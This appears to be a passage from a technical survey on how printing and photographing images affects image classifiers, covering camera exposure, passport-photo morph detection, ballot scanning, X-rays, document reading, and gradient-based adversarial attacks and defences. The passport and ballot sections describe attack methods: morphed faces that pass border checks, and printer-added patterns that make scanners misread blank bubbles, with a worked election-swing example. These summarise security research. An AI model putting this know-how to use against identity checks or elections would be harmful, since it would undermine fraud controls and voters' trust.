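The positions of the four corners determine all eight numbers, so software can straighten the print. Straightening calculates new pixel values from the old ones, which slightly softens edges and texture but hardly affects colour. If a camera is 30 cm from an A4 page that leans back by 10 degrees, the far edge looks about 16% shorter than the near edge. For a 2 cm print in the middle of the page, the difference is about 1%.

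The same tilt can put part of a large print out of focus, because a lens 30 cm away may keep only about a centimetre of depth sharp. Slight blur merges the printed dots into smoother tones and reduces moiré, but it also softens the edges in the picture.

Automatic exposure is usually set for a medium average brightness, so a camera with a simple light meter makes a white page look grey. A 2.1 by 1.6 cm picture covers about half a percent of an A4 page, so it hardly affects the average. Modern cameras measure several areas and partly correct for this darkening. Underexposure hides texture in the shadows and makes noise more visible. Overexposure turns light areas plain white, and no later step can recover the edges or colours there.

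The camera then applies white balance, denoising, sharpening and compression, all of which the original file has usually been through once already. Denoising can remove fine texture along with the printed dots, and sharpening can make the dots more visible.

Finally, someone crops the photograph to the print. If the crop has fewer pixels than the original file, it loses fine detail. If it has many more, shrinking it to the network's input size averages out noise and printed dots. A loose crop adds a white border and makes the object smaller, and a tight crop can cut off part of the object.

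Developers often imitate these steps in software when they train networks for printed pictures. *StegaStamp* moves the corners by up to 10% of the picture's size, blurs the picture, and shifts each colour channel by up to 10% of its range. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) adds camera noise and changes in contrast, which it attributes to light, printing material and other causes. Developers choose such ranges partly by guesswork, which they can avoid by using a real camera.

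### Photographs of screens and prints

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset by photographing ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room. Its test split has 1,000 source pictures from 200 categories. They photographed each picture with two ceiling lamps on and again with the lamps off, each time taking five shots with automatic exposure and one with each of 27 manual settings.

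The manual settings combine three values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. ISO sets how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal, and a high value makes noise more visible. Shutter speed sets how long light reaches the sensor, and a long exposure blurs anything that moves. Aperture is the width of the lens opening, and a wide one leaves less of the scene in focus. For the same scene, the brightness of the photograph is roughly

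$$\text{brightness}\propto\frac{\text{ISO}\times t}{N^2}$$

where *t* is the exposure time and *N* the aperture number, which is higher for a narrower opening. ISO ran from 250 to 16,000, exposure time from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second, and aperture from f/16 to f/5. The brightest setting is therefore about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, and some of the photographs show almost nothing recognisable.

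The 11 networks in the study averaged 90.7% accuracy on the original files and 59.9% on photographs of them on a screen, taken with automatic exposure. With the best manual setting, chosen afterwards from the results, they averaged 88.0%, less than 3 points below the originals. Even the average over all 27 manual settings, 65.5%, was higher than the result for automatic exposure, which suggests that the camera's automatic mode was poorly suited to this scene.

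Adding two elaborate sets of software distortions to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on the photographs in ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training pictures with photographs from a separate part of ImageNet-ES raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES to between 54% and 56%.

Screens give off their own light, so room lighting affects them less than it affects most objects. They can also add moiré and grid patterns to a photograph. A small network described in *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) correctly distinguished original from re-photographed images in 445 of 450 tests. Baek, Park and colleagues suggested that real objects or printed photographs would be more realistic than screens.

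In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the same 1,000 pictures on A4 sheets of PVC, a plastic that resists glare and creasing. They compared 72, 300 and 600 dots per inch and chose 600 for its quality. The camera stood 28 cm from the sheet, and two lamps provided six combinations of strength and direction. The resulting test set, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

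The table gives average top-1 accuracy for 12 model configurations (11 networks, one of them with two kinds of training).

| Exposure | Screen (ImageNet-ES) | Print (ImageNet-ES-Diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original files) | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Automatic | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of 27 manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting for both test sets | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
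| Best setting for each picture and network | 95.4% | 77.3% |

### Choosing an exposure by confidence

Lens is a method that Baek, Han and colleagues introduced together with the printed test set. The camera photographs a scene with several settings, and the network labels every photograph. The system then keeps the photograph for which the network gives its top label the highest probability:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\,\max_{c}\,P(c\mid x_p)$$

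Here *x* with index *p* is the photograph taken with setting *p*, and *c* runs over the possible labels. The method needs no extra training or correct labels, but it needs several photographs of a scene that stays still. Taking photographs with all 27 settings took 2.41 seconds. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds but lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a small classifier, from 39.6% to 31.4% on the prints. With automatic exposure, the classifier scored 19.9%.

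Baek, Han and colleagues conclude that a camera's exposure should be set to suit the network, because automatic exposure is designed to make pictures look good to people. They also report that Lens can make up for a 50-fold difference in network size. On the prints, EfficientNet-B3 scored 55.7% with Lens, while the much larger OpenCLIP-h scored 45.5% with automatic exposure.

Their own results suggest that a well-chosen fixed exposure would have provided most of the improvement over automatic exposure. On the prints, a single fixed setting came within 1.5 points of Lens. On the screen photographs, the best manual setting in the 2024 study beat Lens for every network configuration that both studies tested, although that setting was chosen in hindsight.

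The last row of the table gives an upper limit that no real system can rely on reaching. It counts a picture as correct if the network labels any of its 27 photographs correctly. With 27 tries per picture, a network can score higher on the screen photographs than on the original files.

### The same pictures in larger prints

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested whether these results depended on how the pictures were printed and photographed. They picked 20 of the 1,000 source pictures at random and printed each in two sizes on letter-size vinyl paper at 600 dots per inch. The small prints used one dot per pixel, and the large ones were 13 cm wide.

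The camera stood 21 cm from the page, with a studio light at five strengths. The researchers photographed both sizes at a wide lens setting and again zoomed in, giving four set-ups. At each light strength they took three photographs with automatic exposure and one with each of the 27 manual settings from the original study. They ran the same 12 model configurations on these photographs and on the released benchmark images of the same 20 pictures.

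The table gives average accuracy. Its crop widths are for a typical picture, 500 pixels wide in the original file. The researchers picked the best fixed setting afterwards, separately for each row.

| Set-up | Print width | Crop width, pixels | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print | 2.1 cm | 310 | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 2.1 cm | 840 | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
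| Large print | 13 cm | 1,925 | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 13 cm | 5,185 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% |
| Released benchmark images | not stated | 278 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% |

With automatic exposure, enlarging the print raised accuracy by 32 points using the same camera, lens setting, light and paper. Zooming in on the small print added only 7 points, even though the crop then had more pixels than the original file. The small print had few dots per pixel, so much of the lost detail was probably missing from the print itself.

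Print size affected some networks much more than others. With the wide lens setting and automatic exposure, going from small to large prints raised accuracy from 20% to 70% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only from 89% to 95% for DINOv2-g, a much larger network trained on 142 million pictures.

The original benchmark probably used small prints too. Baek, Han and colleagues do not fully describe how they scaled the pictures, but the crop widths in their released images roughly follow the widths of the files, as they would if the pictures were printed at one dot per pixel. A file 500 pixels wide typically gives a crop about 280 pixels wide, and the one file 2,304 pixels wide gives a crop of 1,370.

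Lens lost its advantage over automatic exposure in all four new set-ups. It had beaten automatic exposure by 21 points on the released images of these 20 pictures, but was about 1 point behind on average in the new photographs. Lens stayed within 3 points of the best fixed setting in every row of the table. Automatic exposure changed much more, from 23 points below the best fixed setting on the released images to nearly matching it in the new photographs. Lens's advantage on the benchmark therefore seems to come mainly from unusually poor automatic exposures. Lens still helped some weaker networks, including ResNet-50, which gained 3 to 13 points in three of the four set-ups.

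Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the automatic exposures in the benchmark were so poor. The released images look darker and blurrier than their own, and they suggest four possible causes:

- The original prints or photographs may have lost more detail, for example through scaling, printing or focus.
- The camera may have set the exposure for the white page and left the small picture too dark.
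- The lighting may have been harder, although the published description gives no clear sign of this.
- The two cameras may choose exposures and process images differently.

The white page cannot fully explain the problem, because the new small prints also sat on a large white page and automatic exposure still came within about 1 point of the best fixed setting. If the page caused the problem, the original camera must have responded to it differently.

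Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) reuse the released images in *Measurement Plasticity*. They point out that choosing by confidence alone can favour a photograph that the network labels confidently but wrongly. Their method instead keeps several photographs whose internal features resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and takes a vote among the resulting labels. On the printed test set, CLIP scored 37.7% with automatic exposure, 61.1% with Lens and 67.3% with the new method. The gain over automatic exposure depends on the same poor exposures, so it could be much smaller with another camera or larger prints.

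Print size, framing and exposure can therefore account for much of a measured "printing effect". The fall from 90.7% to 34.2% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse comes from one way of printing and photographing pictures, and a different set-up could give a much smaller loss. A useful report of such a test would state the width of the print, the number of camera pixels across it, and how the camera set the exposure. Tests of deliberately altered prints also need photographs of unaltered prints from the same set-up as a baseline.

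The re-examination used only 20 pictures, so a single picture that a network gets wrong in every light lowers its accuracy by 5 points. The 1-point differences between Lens and automatic exposure therefore mean little, but the differences of 20 to 30 points are harder to attribute to chance. The sample was also harder than average, since Lens scored 49.0% on the released images of these 20 pictures and 59.8% on the full set. Yuan and colleagues used only one camera and did not have the original print files.

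They also ran a pilot without printing, using four scale models: a dog, two cars and a frog. They photographed each under three kinds of lighting, including backlighting, with automatic exposure and 288 manual settings. The networks averaged 62.5% with automatic exposure and 51.4% with Lens. Automatic exposure did better for eight of the 12 network configurations, Lens did better for two, and two were tied. Each network was tested on only 12 combinations of object and lighting, so one more right answer would raise its score by about 8 points. For almost every combination, at least one of the 288 settings led to the right answer, but Lens often failed to choose one.

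## Printed passport photos, ballots, X-rays and documents

Some passport offices scan printed photographs that applicants send in, and many US election offices scan paper ballots. Doctors photograph X-rays with their phones to get a colleague's opinion, and companies extract data from photographed invoices and forms. Studies of neural networks in these four uses have found anything from a slight loss of accuracy to complete failure. The results only partly support the natural explanation that printing and re-capture mostly destroy fine detail, so that tasks that depend on faint traces fail while tasks that depend on large shapes lose little accuracy.

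### Passport photos

Face morphing blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. If a wanted person has an accomplice who looks similar, the accomplice can apply for a passport with a morph of their two faces. The passport is genuine, and an automatic border gate may accept either of them as its holder.

Older morphing programs mark matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes, shift the points on each face to their average positions and blend the colours. This can leave double edges or ghostly outlines. Newer programs use a generative network to blend internal descriptions of the two faces and turn the blend into a new picture. These morphs have fewer visible flaws but can still have unusual fine texture. Single-image detectors search the submitted photograph for traces of either kind, while differential detectors also use a trusted live photograph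 of the person.

Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, tested whether single-image detectors still work on paper photographs. They printed 204 genuine portraits and 5,483 morphs from an existing benchmark at 7 by 10 cm on glossy paper, then scanned the prints at 300 and 600 dots per inch to create a test set called MAD22-PS. The eight detectors had been trained only on digital images.

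A detector gives each photograph a score, and the passport office flags photographs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold means the office flags fewer genuine photographs but misses more morphs. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs missed equals the share of genuine photographs flagged. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and random scores give about 50%. The table shows each detector's average EER over six morphing programs.

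| Detector | Digital files | Printed, scanned at 600 dpi | Printed, scanned at 300 dpi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | 1.06% | 7.27% | 8.41% |
| FD-MAD | 5.10% | 77.51% | 75.58% |
| OrthoMAD | 8.70% | 32.78% | 30.38% |
| Inception-MAD | 9.66% | 31.25% | 33.99% |
| MADation (ViT-B) | 11.89% | 53.56% | 56.16% |
| MADation (ViT-L) | 11.95% | 35.59% | 34.45% |
| MixFaceNet-MAD | 12.83% | 36.83% | 31.21% |
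| PCA-MAD | 26.82% | 60.03% | 63.60% |
| Average | 11.00% | 41.85% | 41.72% |

An EER above 50% means that the detector tends to give genuine photographs higher morph scores than it gives morphs. FD-MAD, which analyses frequency content, had an EER of 100% for three of the six morphing programs. It gave every printed morph from those programs a lower morph score than every printed genuine photograph. Reversing its scores would have made it perfect on those morphs, but nobody could have known this in advance, and the reversed detector would fail on digital files. For two of the other programs, FD-MAD still usually scored morphs higher than genuine photographs, with EERs of 27% and 38%.

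The average of 41.85% is slightly better than chance, but the eight detectors vary widely. One still works fairly well, four are weak and three are worse than chance.

Scanning at a higher resolution hardly changed the average. A second scanner gave averages of 39.78% at 300 dots per inch and 38.96% at 600. At 300 dots per inch, a print of this size already gives about 830 by 1,180 pixels. Many classifiers take only 224 by 224, so shrinking the scan to fit probably removes most of the extra detail. All the prints came from one laser printer, and another printer or paper could give quite different results.

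Printed morphs from generative networks were the hardest to detect, with average equal error rates (EERs) of 52% to 61%, compared with 23% to 37% for printed morphs from older methods. For morphs made with FaceMorpher, an older program, the EER rose from 0.70%, which is almost perfect detection, to 25.90% after printing.

Printed morphs were at least as useful to an impostor as digital ones. Paulo and colleagues ran four face-recognition systems at a threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of comparisons between different people. The systems accepted at least 93% of the printed morphs from every program. At a stricter 0.1% threshold, the ArcFace system accepted 77% of one program's morphs as digital files and 90% after printing and scanning at 600 dots per inch. *The Impact of Print-Scanning in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios* (2024) also found that printing and scanning made morphs somewhat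 more likely to pass. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing smooths away unnatural fine detail but preserves the overall structure of the face.

### False alarms on genuine photographs

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported a different failure in tests of morph detectors on photographs printed on a photo printer and scanned at 300 pixels per inch. Three of the detectors missed very few morphs but also flagged most of the genuine scans as morphs.

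The two results are compatible because an evaluator chooses the EER threshold after seeing the scores, while a passport office has to set its threshold beforehand. If printing raised every score by the same amount, the EER would stay the same, but a threshold set on digital files could flag nearly every photograph. SelfMAD++ could have this problem despite its low EER on prints.

False alarms matter because nearly all applicants are honest. Suppose 100,000 people apply and ten of them submit morphs. With SelfMAD++'s error rates of 7.27% on prints, an office would miss about one morph and have to investigate nearly 7,300 genuine photographs.

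Comparing the submitted photograph with a live one improves detection. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, one of the leading differential detectors in 2026 catches about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs. In the same example, it would catch about seven of the ten morphs and raise 1,000 false alarms. The figure is not specific to printed photographs. Ngan and Grother (2025) say in *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* that trusted photo capture, such as a passport office taking the photographs itself, significantly reduces the threat.

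### Ballots

A voter marks a paper ballot by filling in a small oval, or bubble, beside a candidate's name. The scanner crops the image of each bubble and classifies it as blank or marked, which looks like one of the easiest tasks in image recognition. *Busting the Paper Ballot* trained six types of classifier for this task, from a linear one with about 2,000 adjustable numbers to large networks with more than 50 million. None of them is used in real elections.

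They printed bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them in greyscale at 200 dots per inch, which gives 40 by 50 pixels per bubble. The table shows accuracy for four of the classifiers on 1,000 bubbles, half of them blank, so guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier | Digital files | Printed and scanned | Printed and scanned, then denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 93.7% | 80.6% | 92.4% |
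| SimpleCNN (three-layer network) | 100.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-20 (20-layer network) | 100.0% | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| Twins (transformer) | 100.0% | 85.5% | 100.0% |

The researchers trained the denoiser, a small network, on the original and printed versions of 10,000 bubbles. It lightened the bubbles and blurred away most of the printed dots. They also trained it to leave digital bubbles unchanged, and the three neural networks kept at least 99.8% accuracy on them. The results are for a single printer and scanner, and a denoiser trained on one printer's dots may work less well on another's.

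Unlike the ballot denoiser, the standard denoising program described earlier increased ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C. The ballot denoiser was trained on one specific kind of damage, and a ballot bubble has little fine detail to lose.

#### Bubbles that only look blank

The same study examined how a dishonest or hacked ballot printer could add a faint pattern to one candidate's bubble, computed to make the classifier read the blank bubble as marked. The researchers judged that people would not notice the pattern on paper if it changed each pixel by no more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

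At that strength, the attack worked on every blank bubble against all six classifiers while the images stayed digital. The table shows how often each classifier, with the denoiser in place, read a printed blank bubble as marked.

| Classifier | Unaltered bubble | Bubble with the attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 15.2% | 100.0% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| Twins (transformer) | 0.0% | 15.6% |
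| ResNet-20 | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SimpleCNN | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Printing and denoising stopped the attack completely on two classifiers and almost completely on a third. The linear classifier would be unsuitable for an election anyway, since it misread 15% of ordinary blank bubbles. CaiT is more worrying because it made no mistakes on unaltered bubbles. Twins had nearly the same error rate at every pattern strength from 4 to 64, which is odd because the attack should work better as the pattern gets stronger.

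Training data also affected whether the printed attacks worked. The researchers trained these six classifiers on clear marks and on more than 400,000 artificial borderline ones, because a real scanner must handle ticks, crosses and half-filled bubbles. Printed attacks failed against classifiers trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, but those classifiers scored below 80% on a test set that included the borderline marks.

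Even a low success rate can change the result of an election. Suppose candidate A has 45% of the ballots, candidate B has 43%, and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. An attacker puts the pattern on B's bubble on every ballot, and the scanner reads it as a mark one time in ten. B then gains a tenth of the blank ballots, or 1.2 points. On a tenth of A's ballots, the scanner detects two marks and returns the ballot to the voter. If 30% of these voters submit it anyway, A loses 1.35 points, and B wins by 44.2% to 43.65%.

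*Busting the Paper Ballot* uses the same rates in a similar example. It also lists 776 state legislative races in five closely contested states in 2020, 21 of which were decided by 2% or less. A presidential race would be a poor target because few voters leave it blank.

The attack would be hard to hide at this scale because the scanner would return about 4.5% of all ballots to voters who had marked only one candidate. A hand count of a sample of the paper ballots could also reveal that the reported winner was wrong, although it might not show why.

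### X-rays

Many hospitals and clinics in poorer countries still use X-ray film, but developers train most chest X-ray classifiers on digital files. Photographing the film with a phone would be a cheap way to use these classifiers. The main tests, from 2020 and 2021, mostly used photographs of X-rays on a computer screen instead, so they measure the effect of the camera and the screen but not of film or paper.

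Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *CheXpedition*, ran ten leading classifiers from a public competition on such photographs. A physician had taken them with an iPhone, holding it steady, centring the lungs and spending at most five seconds on each. The classifiers' average area under the curve (AUC) fell only from 0.924 to 0.916. AUC is the probability that a random X-ray with a disease gets a higher score than a random one without it.

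A follow-up by Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, tested eight classifiers on photographs of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which judges the final yes-or-no answers:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct "disease" and "no disease" answers, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of false alarms and missed cases. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

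The average MCC fell from 0.570 to 0.534, and the drop was statistically significant for all eight classifiers. If half of the patients had the disease and both kinds of error were equally common, this drop would equal a loss of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy. Real test sets are less balanced, so this conversion is only approximate.

Three radiologists who looked at the original X-rays had an average MCC of 0.568. On the photographs, three of the eight classifiers did significantly worse than the radiologists, and the other five did not differ significantly from them. The comparison favours the radiologists, because they did not have to work from photographs.

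The classifiers were weaker at detecting pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, than the average suggests. They scored 0.621 on the original files, below the radiologists' 0.671, and 0.571 on the photographs, where seven of the eight were significantly worse than the radiologists.

*CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) contains more than 10,000 photographs of X-rays displayed on glossy and matte screens, taken in different rooms and lighting. It also includes 200 photographs of real film on a light box, which are closer to the intended use because film is transparent and needs light from behind. The paper describes the data set but does not test any classifiers on it.

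### Documents

Document-reading models turn a picture of a page into text, tables and formulas. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests 58 of them on PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 computer-generated pages such as invoices, contracts and medical records. Each page has a clean version, one with simulated damage and one with real damage. The overall score, out of 100, is the average of the scores for text, formulas and tables.

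For the simulated version, software applied one of ten kinds of damage to each page, such as ageing, photocopying, uneven light or heavy compression. The real version combines phone photographs of prints and photocopies with photographs of screens and compressed screenshots, so its average does not measure the effect of printing alone. Some pages were creased or bent, and some photographs were taken at an angle or in poor light.

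Scores fell by an average of 3.34 points with simulated damage and 11.61 points with real damage. General vision-language models lost less than models built only to read documents:

| Type of model | Number tested | Loss, simulated damage | Loss, real damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document readers with separate steps for layout and text | 13 | 5.17 | 14.23 |
| Document readers with a single step | 19 | 4.14 | 12.99 |
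| General vision-language models | 26 | 1.84 | 9.30 |

The simulation was a poor guide for some individual models. These are the scores for five of them:

| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Real damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 |

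TeleOCR, a specialist document reader, was the best of 58 models on clean pages but did much worse than three general models on pages with real damage. Claude Opus 5 did worse with simulated damage than with real damage. A company that chose a model by its score on clean files could easily pick the wrong one for photographed paperwork.

Part of the loss on the real images was unavoidable. Two people checked the images that seemed most likely to be unreadable and found 83 in which they could not reliably read the text, mostly photographs of very long pages. Leaving these out raised the average score of 51 of the models on real damage by 2.32 points, about a fifth of the loss, and hardly changed their ranking.

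Letters on a long page are harder to read when the whole page has to fit into one photograph, because each letter gets fewer pixels. A capital letter in 10-point type is about 2.5 mm high. In a photograph with 4,000 pixels along the length of an A4 page, it is about 34 pixels high, but if the page is four times as long, it is about 8 pixels high. If software then halves the photograph's length and width, the letter is about 4 pixels high, which is about the limit that Vohra and Xu found for current models under good conditions.

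Small losses in the score can also hide serious mistakes. One wrong character on a page of 2,000 changes the text score by only 0.05 points, but that character may be a digit in an amount of money. In photographs and screenshots, models changed a 42% increase in a headline to 43%, added a minus sign to a formula, and turned a price range of $99–499 into $39–99. Even on a clean shipping document, one model changed a total of $426,370 to $420,370.

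### Fine detail and training

The passport study best supports the idea that fine detail explains the differences, because it used the same prints for two tasks. Morph detectors, which depend on faint traces, mostly failed, while face recognition, which depends more on the structure of the face, worked about as well as before.

Even there, lost detail cannot be the whole explanation. If printing had only erased the traces of morphing, FD-MAD's scores would have become random and its EER would have moved towards 50%, not 100%. Some difference in the prints still separated morphs from genuine photographs perfectly, but it moved the scores in the wrong direction. That difference may not have been a trace of morphing. For example, the original morph files could have differed from the genuine ones in sharpness or size, and printing could have changed how that affected the detector.

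The ballot results contradict the explanation more directly. A filled bubble is a large dark shape that people can easily recognise after printing, yet three networks that had been perfect on digital files lost 14 to 25 points of accuracy on prints. The denoiser restored their accuracy, so the prints must still have contained the necessary information. The networks had probably never learned to ignore printed dots. Training on borderline marks may have made this worse, because many of those marks consisted of scattered specks.

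The X-ray results for individual diseases do not fit either:

| Disease | MCC, original files | MCC, photographs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.643 | 0.580 | −0.063 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.621 | 0.571 | −0.049 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) | 0.336 | 0.316 | −0.020 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.587 | 0.574 | −0.012 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.550 | 0.556 | +0.006 |

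The biggest loss was for an enlarged heart, the largest and simplest shape in the list, while there was no loss for fluid in the lungs, which often shows as faint haze and fine lines. The AUC for an enlarged heart fell only from 0.934 to 0.921, so the classifiers still ranked the patients in nearly the same order. The larger fall in MCC could be partly due to the scores shifting relative to a fixed threshold, which could also explain the false alarms in NIST's test. The photographs were also fairly sharp, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if fine detail were lost.

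The 83 unreadable document images had lost detail that no model could recover. People could read the text in the remaining images, but the models' accuracy losses on them still varied widely. Because all the models received the same images, differences in training and design must account for much of that variation.

These results therefore fit better with the distinction that Zhang, Xu and colleagues drew for compressed images, between information that is lost and information that a network fails to use. Paulo and colleagues chose not to retrain their detectors on printed photographs, so their results do not show how much of the loss is permanent. However, they cite earlier studies in which training on simulated prints made morph detectors more robust, which suggests that at least some traces of morphing survive on paper.

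## Adversarial perturbation of digital images

An attacker who alters a digital file controls every pixel value exactly, whereas the faint patterns in the ballot study had to survive printing and scanning.

### Computing the change

The attacker wants the change that most increases the network's error without altering any pixel value by more than ε:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

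Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, *f* the network and δ the change to the picture, where δᵢ is the change to one pixel value. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The most common loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Developers train the network by adjusting it to lower the same loss, while the attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it.

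Trying all permitted changes is impossible, so attackers use the gradient, written ∇ₓL. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Standard software computes the gradient for all pixels at once. The fast gradient sign method then takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, +1 or −1. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 120 becomes 128 if raising it increases the loss, and 112 if lowering it does. Every pixel value moves by the full ε, even where the gradient is small, because the limit applies to each value separately.

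The gradient is exact only for tiny changes, so a single large step can miss the best direction. The iterated form takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

In projected gradient descent (PGD), *xₜ* is the image after *t* steps, and α is the step size. Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8 and α = 2, four upward steps take a pixel from its original value of 120 to 128, and a fifth leaves it there. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel's value moves in the opposite direction.

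Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label and lowers the loss for that label. Both formulas also require access to the network's weights, which makes the attack "white-box". An attacker without that access can compute the change on a similar network, because adversarial pictures made for one network often fool others too. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues call this property transferability in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

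### Why direction matters more than size

A simple linear score shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. A change δ then moves the score by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose all *n* weights have the same magnitude *w*, some positive and some negative, and every pixel value changes by ε, up or down. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, every term is positive and the score moves by *n*ε*w*. If the signs are random, most terms cancel and the score typically moves by only √*n* ε*w*. The matched change therefore moves the score √*n* times as far, or about 388 times as far for the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture.

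With weights of 0.0001 and ε = 8, for example, the aligned change moves the score by 120, while a random one typically moves it by 0.3. To match the effect of an aligned change of 1 step per pixel, random changes would have to be about 388 steps in size, more than the whole range from black to white.

The ratio of 388 is an upper limit for pictures of this size. Unequal weights reduce it, and it would be 1 if a single pixel carried all the weight. Many neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over changes this small.

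### From the first examples to adversarial training

Attacks on learned systems such as spam filters are older than today's image classifiers. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in deep neural networks by fooling them with barely visible changes to images. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method for producing such changes, and attributed the networks' vulnerability to their nearly linear behaviour. In their best-known example, a classifier recognised a panda but labelled the altered image a gibbon with high confidence.

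They also proposed adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered pictures correctly. In 2018, Madry and colleagues strengthened it by using the iterated attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\;\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and the limit applies to every pixel value. Training alternates between the two parts. Software first attacks a batch of training pictures, using the network as it currently is. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Each adjustment changes the gradients, so the next batch needs a new attack.

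Adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training because of the repeated attacks, according to Wang and colleagues. They reduced the computation by training mostly on pictures of 112 by 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. In one test, shrinking the pictures in the first stage reduced that stage's computation to a quarter. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0% on clean pictures and from 54.5% to 52.5% under attack.

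Another way to save computation is to penalise large gradients during training, so that small changes to a picture have less effect on the loss. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues report that this method reached 52% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 56% for adversarial training, and used 60% as much computation.

### Defences that only seemed to work

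Researchers have proposed many other defences, but most failed when tested properly. One cause is gradient masking. For example, if a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-sign attack has no direction to follow. Images that fool the network still exist within the perturbation limit, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient.

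Wiyatno and colleagues report that an attack by Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year. Shortly after the acceptance decisions for a major 2018 conference, several of the accepted defences were found to rely on gradient masking.

In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and used it to retest 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

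RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also records lower accuracies found with other attacks. One defence kept 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.2% when researchers also tested it on adversarial images computed against the network it was built on. Three other published defences in the ranking have accuracies below 0.3%.

### Defended classifiers in 2026

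The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench, and the ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of the networks in the RobustBench ranking. CIFAR-100 has tiny pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 categories.

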